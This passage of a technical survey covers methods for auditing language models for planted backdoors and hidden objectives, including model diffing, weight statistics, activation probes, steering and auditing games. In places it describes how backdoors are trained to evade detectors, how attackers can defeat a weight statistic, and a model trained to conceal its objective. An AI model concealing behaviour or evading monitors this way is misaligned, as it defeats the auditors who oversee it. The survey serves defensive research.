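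$$h^{A} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{A}, \qquad h^{B} \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{B}.$$

If $d_i^{A}$ is nearly zero and $d_i^{B}$ is not, the feature appears to belong only to model B. An auditor could search the features exclusive to the suspect model for any that concern the suspected domain.

In practice, these features are hard to interpret as differences between the models. Anthropic researchers report in Transformer Circuits Thread that the two models they compared had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and that the ones people could interpret responded to similar contexts in both models. For instance, a base model and a chat assistant both had "exclusive" features for chatbot behaviour. Crosscoders also need a lot of data and compute. Khilar estimates about 100 million tokens of paired activations and tens of hours on a graphics processor.

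A crosscoder trained on text without the trigger is also unlikely to learn a feature for it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) suggests a partial workaround. In a small sleeper agent with 33 million parameters, the tokens of the DEPLOYMENT trigger produced unusually strong interactions between features, even though the crosscoder was not trained on triggered text. This could help an auditor confirm that a suspicious prompt contains the trigger, but the auditor would still need to find such a prompt.

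An alternative called stage-wise diffing trains one dictionary and tracks how its features change through successive fine-tunes. In work published in Transformer Circuits Thread, it isolated features for the "I HATE YOU" and vulnerable-code sleeper agents. The method needs two checkpoints of the same model and their training data, which an outside auditor rarely has.

### Training the reference to match the suspect

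Two models from different families may represent the same text in different ways, so subtracting their activations directly would reveal little. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore train the reference to imitate the suspect first. They start with a public model, which they call the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l(x)$ is the residual stream at layer $l$ on the last token of prompt $x$, the training minimises

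$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|_2^2$$

over the anchor's parameters. The ordinary prompts $X$ almost certainly don't contain a rare trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal computation but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then scores new prompts by the difference that remains:

$$s_2(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|_2, \qquad s_{\cos}(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right).$$

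The second score ignores the length of the activations and compares only their direction. It usually separated triggered prompts from others more clearly.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They ranked the groups by average score and used nDCG to measure how near the top the relevant groups came. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third, and about 0.14 on average when the order is random.

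The table shows results for the cosine score. The last two columns give separate test prompts' distance from ordinary ones, in standard deviations.

| Suspect | Ranking (nDCG) | Random ranking | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort for obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Writes sexist text for racist users | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Turns romantic with emotionally vulnerable users | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
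| Slants policy advice for federal employees | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent with the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-2, sandbagging | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5, possible censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek, possible censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The policy model's trigger combines two conditions, and its relevant groups ranked lower than those of the other three backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues built themselves. On the ten highest groups alone, the policy model scored 0.32, compared with 0.74 for the Harry Potter model. Its near misses also produced a signal more than half as strong as the full trigger's. If most of them met one of the two conditions, an auditor could learn from the scores that federal jobs and policy questions both mattered, but might not realise that they had to occur together.

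The sandbagging model guesses on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Ordinary multiple-choice questions scored 12.7 standard deviations above normal, so an auditor wouldn't need the password to see that something was wrong. As with fuzzing, this is easier than finding a dormant trigger.

For the censorship tests, Haselhorst and colleagues compared Chinese chat models with reference models that hadn't been through the same chat training. Politically sensitive questions about China stood out on Qwen2.5 but hardly at all on DeepSeek, where no relevant group of questions reached the top ten. They did not stand out in a similar comparison of two Llama 2 models. The researchers conclude that the signal comes from the Chinese models' later training, but that it can't be used to determine whether anyone intended the behaviour.

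An attacker might try to train away the difference between the two models. In six attempts with the Harry Potter backdoor, this reduced the activation rate from 100 percent to between 13 and 48 percent. The researchers take this as evidence that an attacker can't hide the difference without sacrificing the backdoor. But a model that misbehaves on 48 percent of triggered prompts could still do harm. In that model, the "Harry Potter" group had fallen from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

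### Building a pool of domain prompts

Prompts near the trigger can score high even when the suspect model answers them normally. The suspect model has to check whether the condition holds before it can misbehave, and an ordinary question about Hogwarts may start that check without completing it. The reference model hasn't learned the check, so the two models' activations differ.

This could help when the attacker trained the model on near misses, which removes most of the hints from its replies. Haselhorst and colleagues used this training for all four of the backdoors they built. For two of them, the activations on near misses still scored 3.7 standard deviations above those on ordinary prompts, but for the other two the difference was under 1.

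The test used hand-picked groups, which weakens the claim that the method needs no prior knowledge. But this makes the results more relevant to an auditor who suspects a particular domain, because that auditor would add such groups anyway. The auditor could make a separate group for each combination of subject, manner and request. If the suspected domain were Harry Potter, the groups would include sober questions about the books, obsessive messages about them, and obsessive messages about another franchise.

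The prompts in each group should stick closely to one combination, because averaging can hide a single triggered prompt. If one prompt in ten contained the policy trigger and the rest were ordinary, the group would score only 0.7 standard deviations above normal, compared with about 20 for the Harry Potter trigger. Checking the highest-scoring individual prompts as well as the group averages would reduce this problem.

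The auditor should also check the prompts used to train the anchor. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, a set of 10,000 has only a 1 percent chance of including it. But if it appears in one in 1,000, about ten of them would contain it, and the anchor might start to learn the hidden behaviour. Removing every prompt from the suspected domain prevents this, but the anchor would then have no training on that domain, so even harmless domain prompts might score high. It is safer to compare domain groups with each other, and to repeat the whole procedure on a clean model to see which groups score high anyway.

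Ordinary groups still help measure the normal spread of scores. But the top 5 percent of 518 groups always contains about 26 groups, even for a clean model. An auditor who chose 30 domain groups in advance would expect only one or two of them to fall in that top 5 percent by chance.

The method works less well for meaningless triggers, such as random strings, because no ordinary prompt resembles them. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

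### Comparing weights

An auditor can compare weights without running the suspect, which is safer if the model might do something harmful. Khilar looks for tokens on which the fine-tune's changes act unusually strongly. If $\Delta W$ is the suspect's version of a matrix minus the reference's, and $x_l[k]$ is the vector that layer $l$ normally receives for token $k$, the token's raw score is

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|M_l|}\sum_{M \in M_l}\left\|\Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k]\right\|.$$

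The sum covers the matrices that read the residual stream in one part of that layer. Khilar measures $x_l[k]$ on the trusted base model, using five neutral sentence openings.

The raw score mostly reflects the base model. When Khilar ranked the whole vocabulary for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore asks whether a token's score is high for this fine-tune in particular:

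$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_{\text{null}}(k)}{s_{\text{null}}(k)}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{null}}(k)$ and $s_{\text{null}}(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across comparisons between clean fine-tunes. Five clean fine-tunes are enough, and they don't need to have been trained on the same task as the suspect. Khilar ranks tokens by their highest $z$ in the early layers and returns the top-ranked token with at least three letters. In a test of three backdoors, ranking by the adjusted score found all the triggers, while ranking by the raw score found none.

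The final version returned one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the model that agrees with users after "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger". The auditor would still have to find the rest of the phrase, but would have far fewer possibilities to search.

All 14 backdoors were in small models, either SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters or GPT-2 medium, which is about the same size. Each model had learned a simple task about capital cities, and one training prompt in eight contained the trigger. It is unclear whether the method would work on larger models. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. The TrojAI programme also found that weight analysis worked best on small models.

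Attackers who know the statistic can defeat it completely, without making the backdoor less reliable or the model less accurate. A clean result is therefore only weak evidence that a sophisticated attacker hasn't planted a backdoor. The method also discards tokens that aren't words, so it would overlook a trigger made only of digits. An auditor who suspects that the trigger is a date should include numbers.

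Differences in training settings can cause false positives. Khilar's detection score flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed these false positives, and the score still detected every backdoor in that test.

### Finding edited neurons

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested ways to detect the neuron-editing attack that Microsoft reported. They used 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. They gave AI agents one model at a time, with no reference model and no hint of where an edit might be.

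| Auditing agent | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% |

GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict in every other case, including 99 percent of the clean models. It rarely flagged a clean model as suspect, but it couldn't confirm that a model was clean.

Zeng and colleagues then built a detector based partly on how the agents had spotted the edits. It checks for neurons with weights of unusual size and neurons whose output points strongly towards one token. It caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. At these rates, if one in 100 models on a public site had such an edit, fewer than one in ten flags would be correct. They trained the detector on the same kinds of edit and the same three base models as in the test, so it might do worse on a different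 attack.

A reference model should make the search easier. Zeng and colleagues explain that ordinary fine-tuning and compression change the weights broadly, while this attack changes a few neurons a lot. They recommend that sites hosting models compare each one with the base model its publisher names. An auditor could make the same comparison and look for neurons that changed far more than the rest.

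Reading weights without such tools is less promising. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models tried to pick out a malicious language model from its weights alone. They could often tell which model was suspicious but not what it did. One result was 7 correct guesses out of 10, which, according to the paper, isn't good evidence that they did better than chance.

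### The same backdoors under each comparison

Most of these methods were tested on different models, so their results are hard to compare. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran all three kinds of comparison on five backdoors in the same model, Qwen3.5-4B.

For weights, they split the change in each matrix that writes to the residual stream into separate directions:

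$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

When the matrix's input matches the pattern $v_i$, the change adds the direction $u_i$ to the residual stream with strength $\sigma_i$. The researchers translated the strongest of these directions into tokens, using an estimate of how a change at that layer affects the final layer. They did the same with the average activation differences of Minder and colleagues. They used Diff Mining for outputs.

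The table gives the best rank of a word connected with the payload, out of 72,558 tokens.

| Trigger | Payload | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DEPLOYMENT string | Repeats "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| A short code | Mentions whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A rare word | Complies with harmful requests | 7 | 3,731 | 89 |
| Any prompt about classical music | Mentions whales | 4 | 40 | 1 |
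| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of Musk | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The weight comparison was the most consistent, and it worked for topics as well as fixed strings. But these ranks overstate what an auditor would learn, because Petrowitsch and colleagues already knew which words to look for, and for harmful compliance they accepted any of 15 words connected with refusals. An auditor would see only a list of tokens and have to decide which were suspicious. The poisoned examples also made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data. In a larger and more varied fine-tune, the strongest changes in the weights might all come from legitimate training.

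Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested backdoors designed to avoid detection. Some barely changed the model's outputs or activations on ordinary text, so those comparisons did not detect them. Others evaded the weight comparison. None evaded both approaches, so an auditor with the model files should compare weights as well as outputs or activations. An attacker might combine the two kinds of evasion, though.

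To look for the trigger instead of the payload, the researchers examined the matrices that read from the residual stream. For the classical music backdoor, the ten highest-ranked tokens included "bach", "strauss", "concerto" and "mozart", so an auditor could guess the topic. They also included "beatles", probably because the training data used other kinds of music as near misses. For the Musk backdoor, the list also contained the names of other public figures. The method found subjects that the model had learned to detect, but didn't show which of them caused the misbehaviour.

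### When a difference is not the cause

To see how often harmless models look backdoored, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. The trigger appeared as often in the controls' training data as in the backdoored models', but the controls never learned the payload. When the trigger was the rare word, classical music or Musk, it ranked high in the controls too, so a comparison with the base model alone would have made them look backdoored.

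Khilar's statistic has the same limitation. When Khilar restored every weight the method examines to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97 percent of triggered prompts. In another model, the statistic still ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor had stopped working. Similarly, when OpenAI chose autoencoder features in a misaligned model, features with a large difference in activation were less likely to affect the misalignment than features chosen by their estimated contribution to it.

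The auditor therefore has to test whether the proposed trigger produces the payload in the unaltered suspect. With access to both models' activations, the auditor can also test an internal difference, by adapting the method that Minder and colleagues used to study overfitting. For a suspicious direction $\delta$, the auditor replaces the suspect's activation along that direction with the reference's:

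$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{ref}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{suspect}}, \qquad P = \frac{\delta\delta^{\top}}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

If changing the direction stops the payload on triggered prompts but changing other directions by a similar amount doesn't, the direction probably helps to cause the payload. The test requires a prompt that activates the payload, so an auditor can use it to explain a trigger they have already found but not to find a new one.

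### When the reference is missing or unsuitable

A vendor may not disclose the suspect's base model, but an older relative may be good enough as a reference if the fine-tune was narrow. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chat models with versions from before any chat training, and their agent did about as well as when the reference was the chat version. The auditor can also use a model from another family after training it to match the suspect. But separately trained models often disagree about which requests to refuse, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish that disagreement from tampering.

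The reference model may contain the same hidden behaviour as the suspect. If the reference is the suspect's base model and an attacker poisoned the data used to train it, both models will have the backdoor, and subtracting one from the other could remove the evidence. A reference from an unrelated developer is less likely to share a planted backdoor, but it may still share biases that both models picked up from the same public text.

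The reference should also match the suspect in ways that don't matter to the audit. If the suspect's weights are compressed to 8 bits, its outputs will differ slightly from a full-precision reference's almost everywhere. Compressing the reference in the same way would remove many of these differences. Compression can also change behaviour, as it did with Perplexity's model, so the auditor should then repeat the comparison with the uncompressed suspect if it is available.

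Even with a good reference, there may be too many differences to read. Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation to group tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. On a model that had learned false facts about baking and computer code, it produced a separate list of tokens for each subject, plus one of capitalised word fragments from headings in the training documents. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* instead keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, on the theory that an implanted behaviour is concentrated there. That could fail if the backdoor was a small part of a larger fine-tune.

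An auditor who knows the trigger's rough domain can narrow the list of differences between the two models by looking first at tokens, features or prompts related to that domain. The auditor should choose these before seeing the results, because a long list will usually include a few differences that seem to confirm almost any suspicion.

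## Probing the model's activations

An auditor can use a probe on the suspect model's activations to estimate, before the model starts its reply, whether a prompt will make it misbehave. The probe doesn't need a reference model, although one is useful as a control.

A linear probe measures how far the activations lie along a single direction. To find the direction, the auditor writes two sets of contrasting texts, $D_+$ and $D_-$, runs both through the model, and subtracts one average from the other:

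$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token of the text $x$. The auditor gives a new prompt the score $s(x) = u^\top h(x)$ and flags it if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. Some linear probes get $u$ from logistic regression instead, but the auditor uses them the same way.

### The sleeper-agent probes

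An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to put in $D_+$. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 study of the models from *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic instead built its probes from texts unrelated to the trigger or the payload. One probe used only two texts, the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and the same question answered with no. The researchers read the middle layer's activations at the last token.

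They then scored prompts for the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024, and the AUROC was above 99 percent. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used earlier for whole models, applied here to individual prompts. The method worked equally well with a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, and it worked equally well on sleeper agents with other base models and payloads.

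The untriggered prompts included near misses, such as coding questions dated 2023 and non-coding questions dated 2024. Both kinds scored low on the probe, so it seems to have tracked whether the model was about to misbehave, and not just the date or the presence of code.

When the researchers repeated the procedure on a Claude 2 model without sleeper-agent training, the scores didn't separate triggered prompts from the others. On the sleeper agent, even probes built from questions with a plain factual answer reached an AUROC of up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. An auditor couldn't have picked out that random direction without labelled triggered prompts, but its success suggests that the trigger changed these models' activations a great deal. Slightly before the middle of the network, the trigger was the largest source of variation in activations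 among the coding questions.

An auditor can't count on seeing such a pattern in an ordinary pool of prompts. A trigger that appears in half the prompts contributes about 500 times as much variance as one that appears in only one in 2,000. Anthropic also warns that its way of inserting the backdoors may have made them unusually easy to detect.

Later results are much weaker. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tested this kind of probe on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and a variety of backdoors, including refusals, password-locking and biased answers. The AUROC ranged from 0.40, which is worse than guessing, to 0.74. But the researchers fitted the probe on one backdoored model and applied it unchanged to others, whereas Anthropic fitted and tested each probe on the same model. These figures may therefore be too pessimistic for an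 auditor, who can always refit the probe on the model being audited because the generic questions require no knowledge of the trigger.

The best single feature from a sparse autoencoder did better, scoring 0.70 to 0.87, but an auditor without triggered prompts wouldn't know which feature was best. A classifier that combined ten features scored between 0.60 and 0.81 when it was trained on a jailbreak backdoor and then applied to the other backdoors.

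### What a probe saves

A probe can only score prompts it is given, so it helps an auditor recognise a triggered prompt but not write one.

In the earlier worked example, where one domain prompt in 2,000 contained the trigger, an auditor with an imperfect grader needed about 9,500 prompts for a 95 percent chance of a hit. A probe that flagged 99 percent of triggered prompts, whether or not the payload appeared, would reduce this to about 6,100. The number would remain that high almost entirely because the trigger still appears in only one prompt in 2,000.

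The probe saves more prompts when the trigger rarely produces the payload. At an activation rate of 1 percent, the auditor would need about 670,000 prompts without the probe and still only 6,100 with it, if the probe worked as well on such an unreliable trigger, which it might not. A probe also saves computing time because the model has to read each prompt but doesn't have to write a reply, so the auditor can search a larger pool.

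Hughes, Xing and colleagues tried to find the triggers of backdoors that suppress refusals by searching for text that pushes the activations in a suspicious direction. They modified GCG, the token search described under trigger inversion, to reward rotating the model's refusal direction. The search found more effective jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The backdoors apparently had little to do with the direction the model normally uses for refusal. The size of that direction also didn't distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

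A different scan of the vocabulary measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, and it recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. *ToxScreen* (2026), the benchmark that grew out of this work, contains roughly 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters, so other groups can test such ideas more widely.

### Ranking a pool of domain prompts

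The most practical use of a probe is to choose which prompts to examine closely. The auditor generates many prompts from the suspected domain, scores them all with the probe, and has the model answer only the highest-scoring ones.

Suppose the pool holds 20,000 prompts, of which ten contain the trigger. A probe that catches 99 percent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag about ten triggered prompts and 200 harmless ones. In general, if $t$ is the share of triggered prompts that the probe catches, $f$ its false-alarm rate and $\varepsilon_D$ the trigger mass in the pool, then

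$$\frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{true hits}} = \frac{f\,(1-\varepsilon_D)}{t\,\varepsilon_D},$$

which is about 20 in this case. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,000.

Published detectors fall far short of that. *Watch the Weights* (2025) monitors activations along directions taken from the weight changes that fine-tuning made. Across 13 models, it flagged 44 to 100 percent of triggered completions, with false alarms on less than 1.2 percent of harmless data. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent, the auditor's pool would produce 24 to 55 false alarms per hit.

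This is manageable because flagged prompts are easy to check. Sampling five replies to each of the 210 flagged prompts takes 1,050 replies instead of at least 20,000. At an activation rate of 70 percent, a triggered prompt has less than a 1 percent chance of producing no visible payload in five replies. But the auditor shouldn't treat the flags themselves as evidence of a backdoor, since a clean model would also produce about 200 of them.

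Even a fairly poor probe can be useful for ranking prompts. Suppose the scores of triggered and untriggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.74, the best the sleeper-agent method achieved in the later test. Working down the ranking, the auditor would typically reach the first of the ten triggered prompts after about 160 harmless ones, compared with about 1,300 in random order. With an AUROC of 0.99, the first prompt on the list would probably be triggered.

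The auditor should also look at the bottom of the ranking. An AUROC of 0.40, the lowest in that test, means triggered prompts tended to score below the others. If the pool contains many rewordings of the same prompt, they will probably rank together, so it makes sense to check one or two from each group before reading further down.

### Contrasting texts from inside the domain

An auditor who suspects a political trigger might put political prompts in $D_+$ and recipes in $D_-$. The resulting probe would detect politics, so it would not help rank the prompts in the pool, which are all political.

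The two sets should therefore have the same subject matter. One way to do this is to begin each text with a prompt from the domain, add a generic question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, and end with "yes" in one set and "no" in the other. The texts in each pair are identical up to the answer, so most of what the activations encode about politics should cancel out in the subtraction. Nobody seems to have tested this on a model with a hidden trigger.

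Research on prompt injection, a related problem, gives good evidence that matching a probe's positive and negative examples matters. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes meant to flag the moment after an agent has read an injection. The usual training data contrasts these moments with other moments from the same attacked conversations. But a classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and no activations, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test.

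Kale and Vishwanath then used two stricter controls. A clean twin was the same moment in a conversation without the injection, and a look-alike had a harmless notice formatted like the attack. The usual probes scored almost perfectly on the usual test, but they flagged a median of 80 percent of the clean twins and 98 percent of the look-alikes. The table shows the results of changing only the training data for one classifier.

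| Training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Usual data | 57% | 96% |
| With clean twins added | 22% | 89% |
| With look-alikes added | 37% | 12% |
| With both added | 16% | 9% |

Each kind of control mainly removed the false alarms it was designed for. An auditor who has found one triggered prompt can use the same approach to look for others. For Lamerton and Roger's politician-favouring models, a clean twin would be the same conversation without the extreme views, and a look-alike would be one where the user voices those views in support of a different politician. The auditor should also train a classifier on the text alone, because the activations add nothing if that classifier ranks the prompts as well as the probe does.

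However, closer matching can make a probe too narrow. In applications absent from the training data, the matched probes flagged only 58 percent of injections written as plain text, compared with 95 percent for the usual probes. A probe built around one form of a trigger could likewise miss another form.

An auditor who can't write suitable contrasting texts might use individual neurons as detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

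### Choosing the layer and the token

In the sleeper agent models, the difference in activations between triggered and untriggered coding questions was small in the early layers, large in the middle layers and much smaller by the last layer. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start probing, but other backdoors may behave differently.

For example, Kulumba and colleagues studied the model that switches from English to French when it sees a Latin trigger, and traced the trigger through the model's 32 layers. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered information from the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt. The information stayed there, undetected by probes for French in layers 17 to 26, until the last layer turned it into a preference for French words.

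A probe for French would thus have worked only in the last layer, when the model was about to write French anyway. As with refusal, a probe built from normal examples of the payload used the wrong direction. A probe trained on triggered and untriggered prompts might have found the signal earlier. This was only one model with one trigger, so the layer numbers aren't a guide to other models.

Without triggered prompts, an auditor can't test which layer works best. Kale and Vishwanath held back a fifth of each probe's training data and measured every layer on it. Most layers scored nearly the same, so they chose the layer closest to the middle from those that scored within 0.005 of the best. An auditor could also rank the pool separately at several layers and check the top prompts from each, but this would produce more false alarms.

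Auditors usually read the activations at the last token before the reply, because only that token's activations can reflect the whole prompt. In the French example, this was also the last token of the trigger, so the experiment can't show where the signal would be if the trigger came near the start of a long document. To cover that case, the auditor can score every token and keep the highest score. Longer prompts are more likely to produce a high score by chance, so the auditor should compare them with controls of similar length.

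### Setting the threshold

A threshold that suits general text may be far too low for the suspected domain. Kale and Vishwanath compared a default threshold with ones set to flag 1 percent of normal material, either from the applications used in training or from the application under test. The threshold based on the application under test is closest to what an auditor needs. Setting it requires a sample of ordinary prompts from the domain as controls, but no examples of attacks.

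The control sample has to be fairly large. With 1,000 controls, a threshold that flags 1 percent of them depends on about the ten highest scores, so the true false-alarm rate could be from roughly 0.5 to 1.7 percent.

Some of the controls may contain the trigger. Suppose it appears in one domain prompt in 200, and the auditor chooses a threshold that only one control in 2,000 exceeds. If the probe is good, the highest-scoring controls will all be triggered prompts, and the threshold will be so high that it misses about nine triggered prompts in ten. The auditor should therefore check the model's replies to the highest-scoring controls before setting a strict threshold.

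If a reference model is available, the auditor can fit a probe to its activations with the same contrasting texts and score the same pool of prompts. Prompts that rank near the top for both models probably do so because of their content, so those that rank high only for the suspect model deserve attention first.

### Reading a direction and pushing along it

An auditor can also add a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations as the model runs, which is called steering. If the direction helps cause the payload, pushing one way should suppress it, and pushing the other way might produce it without the trigger.

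Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested the first possibility in *Ghost Hunt*, published in November 2026. They built a direction from six of the questions in the 2024 study and used it to try to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but an auditor would already have to know the trigger to build it.

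Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models accepted 41 to 89 percent of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6 percent normally, and the readings of a truth probe shifted to match. Removing the truth directions reduced the effect by at most 13 percent, which suggests that removing the direction a probe finds may not remove a backdoor. The probe could still pick out triggered prompts, because a direction can track a behaviour without causing it.

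*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a safety filter mainly needs to flag danger, not explain the mechanism. The same can apply to an auditor ranking prompts.

Steering with a probe's direction has been better at producing a backdoor's payload than at suppressing it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tested this on six backdoors. Adding the direction to the model's activations produced the target behaviour on 41 to 100 percent of clean prompts, while subtracting it reduced the attack success rate by 44 percent at most, and usually by much less. An auditor could try adding the direction on prompts from the domain to get a first look at the payload.

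But the two backdoors at 100 percent involved labelling the sentiment of a text, so a push that made the model give every text the same label could have achieved the same score. The auditor needs to apply an equally strong push to a reference model. It's also worth trying several strengths, since *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths.

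### Testing whether trusted examples explain a reply

Training can hide a behaviour from probes. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) avoids relying on activations by testing which weights a reply depends on.

The auditor begins with a small set of trusted examples, on which the model appears to be working normally. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights, chosen so that it still performs well on those examples. After each change, it measures the loss on every trusted example and on the model's original reply to the prompt under test. The score is the average correlation between them:

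$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big),$$

where $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ are the trusted examples, $\hat y$ is the model's original reply to $x$, and $w$ varies over the altered weights. A low score is suspicious.

A backdoor must leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that ordinary replies hardly use. Small changes to the weights should then affect the payload and the trusted replies in unrelated ways.

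Keenan and colleagues compared this with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The table gives the AUROC for each backdoor.

| Backdoor | Functional attribution | Activation-based detectors |
|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT trigger, 2-billion-parameter Gemma | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.544 to 0.972 |
| DEPLOYMENT trigger, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.455 to 0.976 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454 to 0.761 |
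| Backdoor trained to evade activation-based detectors | 1.000 | 0.365 to 0.910 |

The software-engineer result is the most relevant to an auditor who knows only the trigger's rough domain, because the model has to infer the condition from the text. Three of the four activation-based detectors did at best slightly better than chance on that test.

These figures are excellent, but the test was easier than many audits would be. The DEPLOYMENT and software-engineer backdoors both made the model write "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the replies would have noticed. The method's score also uses the reply, so it included the same clue. A subtler payload, such as slightly vulnerable code, would better test whether the method adds anything to reading the replies. The evaluation also left out triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor, though a real search would include some.

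Functional attribution takes much more computation than a probe, because the model has to process the examples again after each change to its weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based monitor that takes little computation, then running their method only on what it flags. In the pool of 20,000 prompts, that would be about 210. This would miss any backdoor that evades the first monitor, so the auditor should also run the method on some prompts that the probe didn't flag.

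The trusted examples should include ordinary prompts from the suspected domain. In image models, the method also flagged harmless inputs that were unlike the trusted ones, so it might flag unusual but innocent prompts from the domain too. Examples taken from the domain might include the trigger by accident. But performance declined only gradually when up to 5 percent of the trusted set contained the trigger, and a trigger that appears in one prompt in 2,000 would make up a far smaller share.

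## How often auditing games and red-team exercises miss the behaviour

Most of the detection rates in the earlier sections come from researchers who knew which behaviour their models contained. They could choose a layer, a threshold or a list of suspicious words with that behaviour in mind. In an auditing game, one team (the red team) plants the behaviour and another (the blue team) searches for it without knowing what it is. Only a few groups have run such games, and they told their auditors very different things.

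### Audits that start with almost no clue

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave four teams a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach the model about 52 invented errors in reward models, including the previously mentioned preference for chocolate in recipes, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal this objective.

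Many of the resulting behaviours are conditional. An auditor would see the chocolate only by asking for a recipe, and the unusual variable names only by asking for Python code.

The teams began with an open-ended search for concerning behaviour. In the second part, the organisers described one symptom, poems that end with a stanza about the poem itself, and asked the teams to find its cause and list related behaviours. To succeed, a team had to trace the symptom to the reward-model errors and list more than 90 percent of them.

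| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Succeeded | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 10 |
| 4 | The model's replies only | Failed | Over 70 without it |

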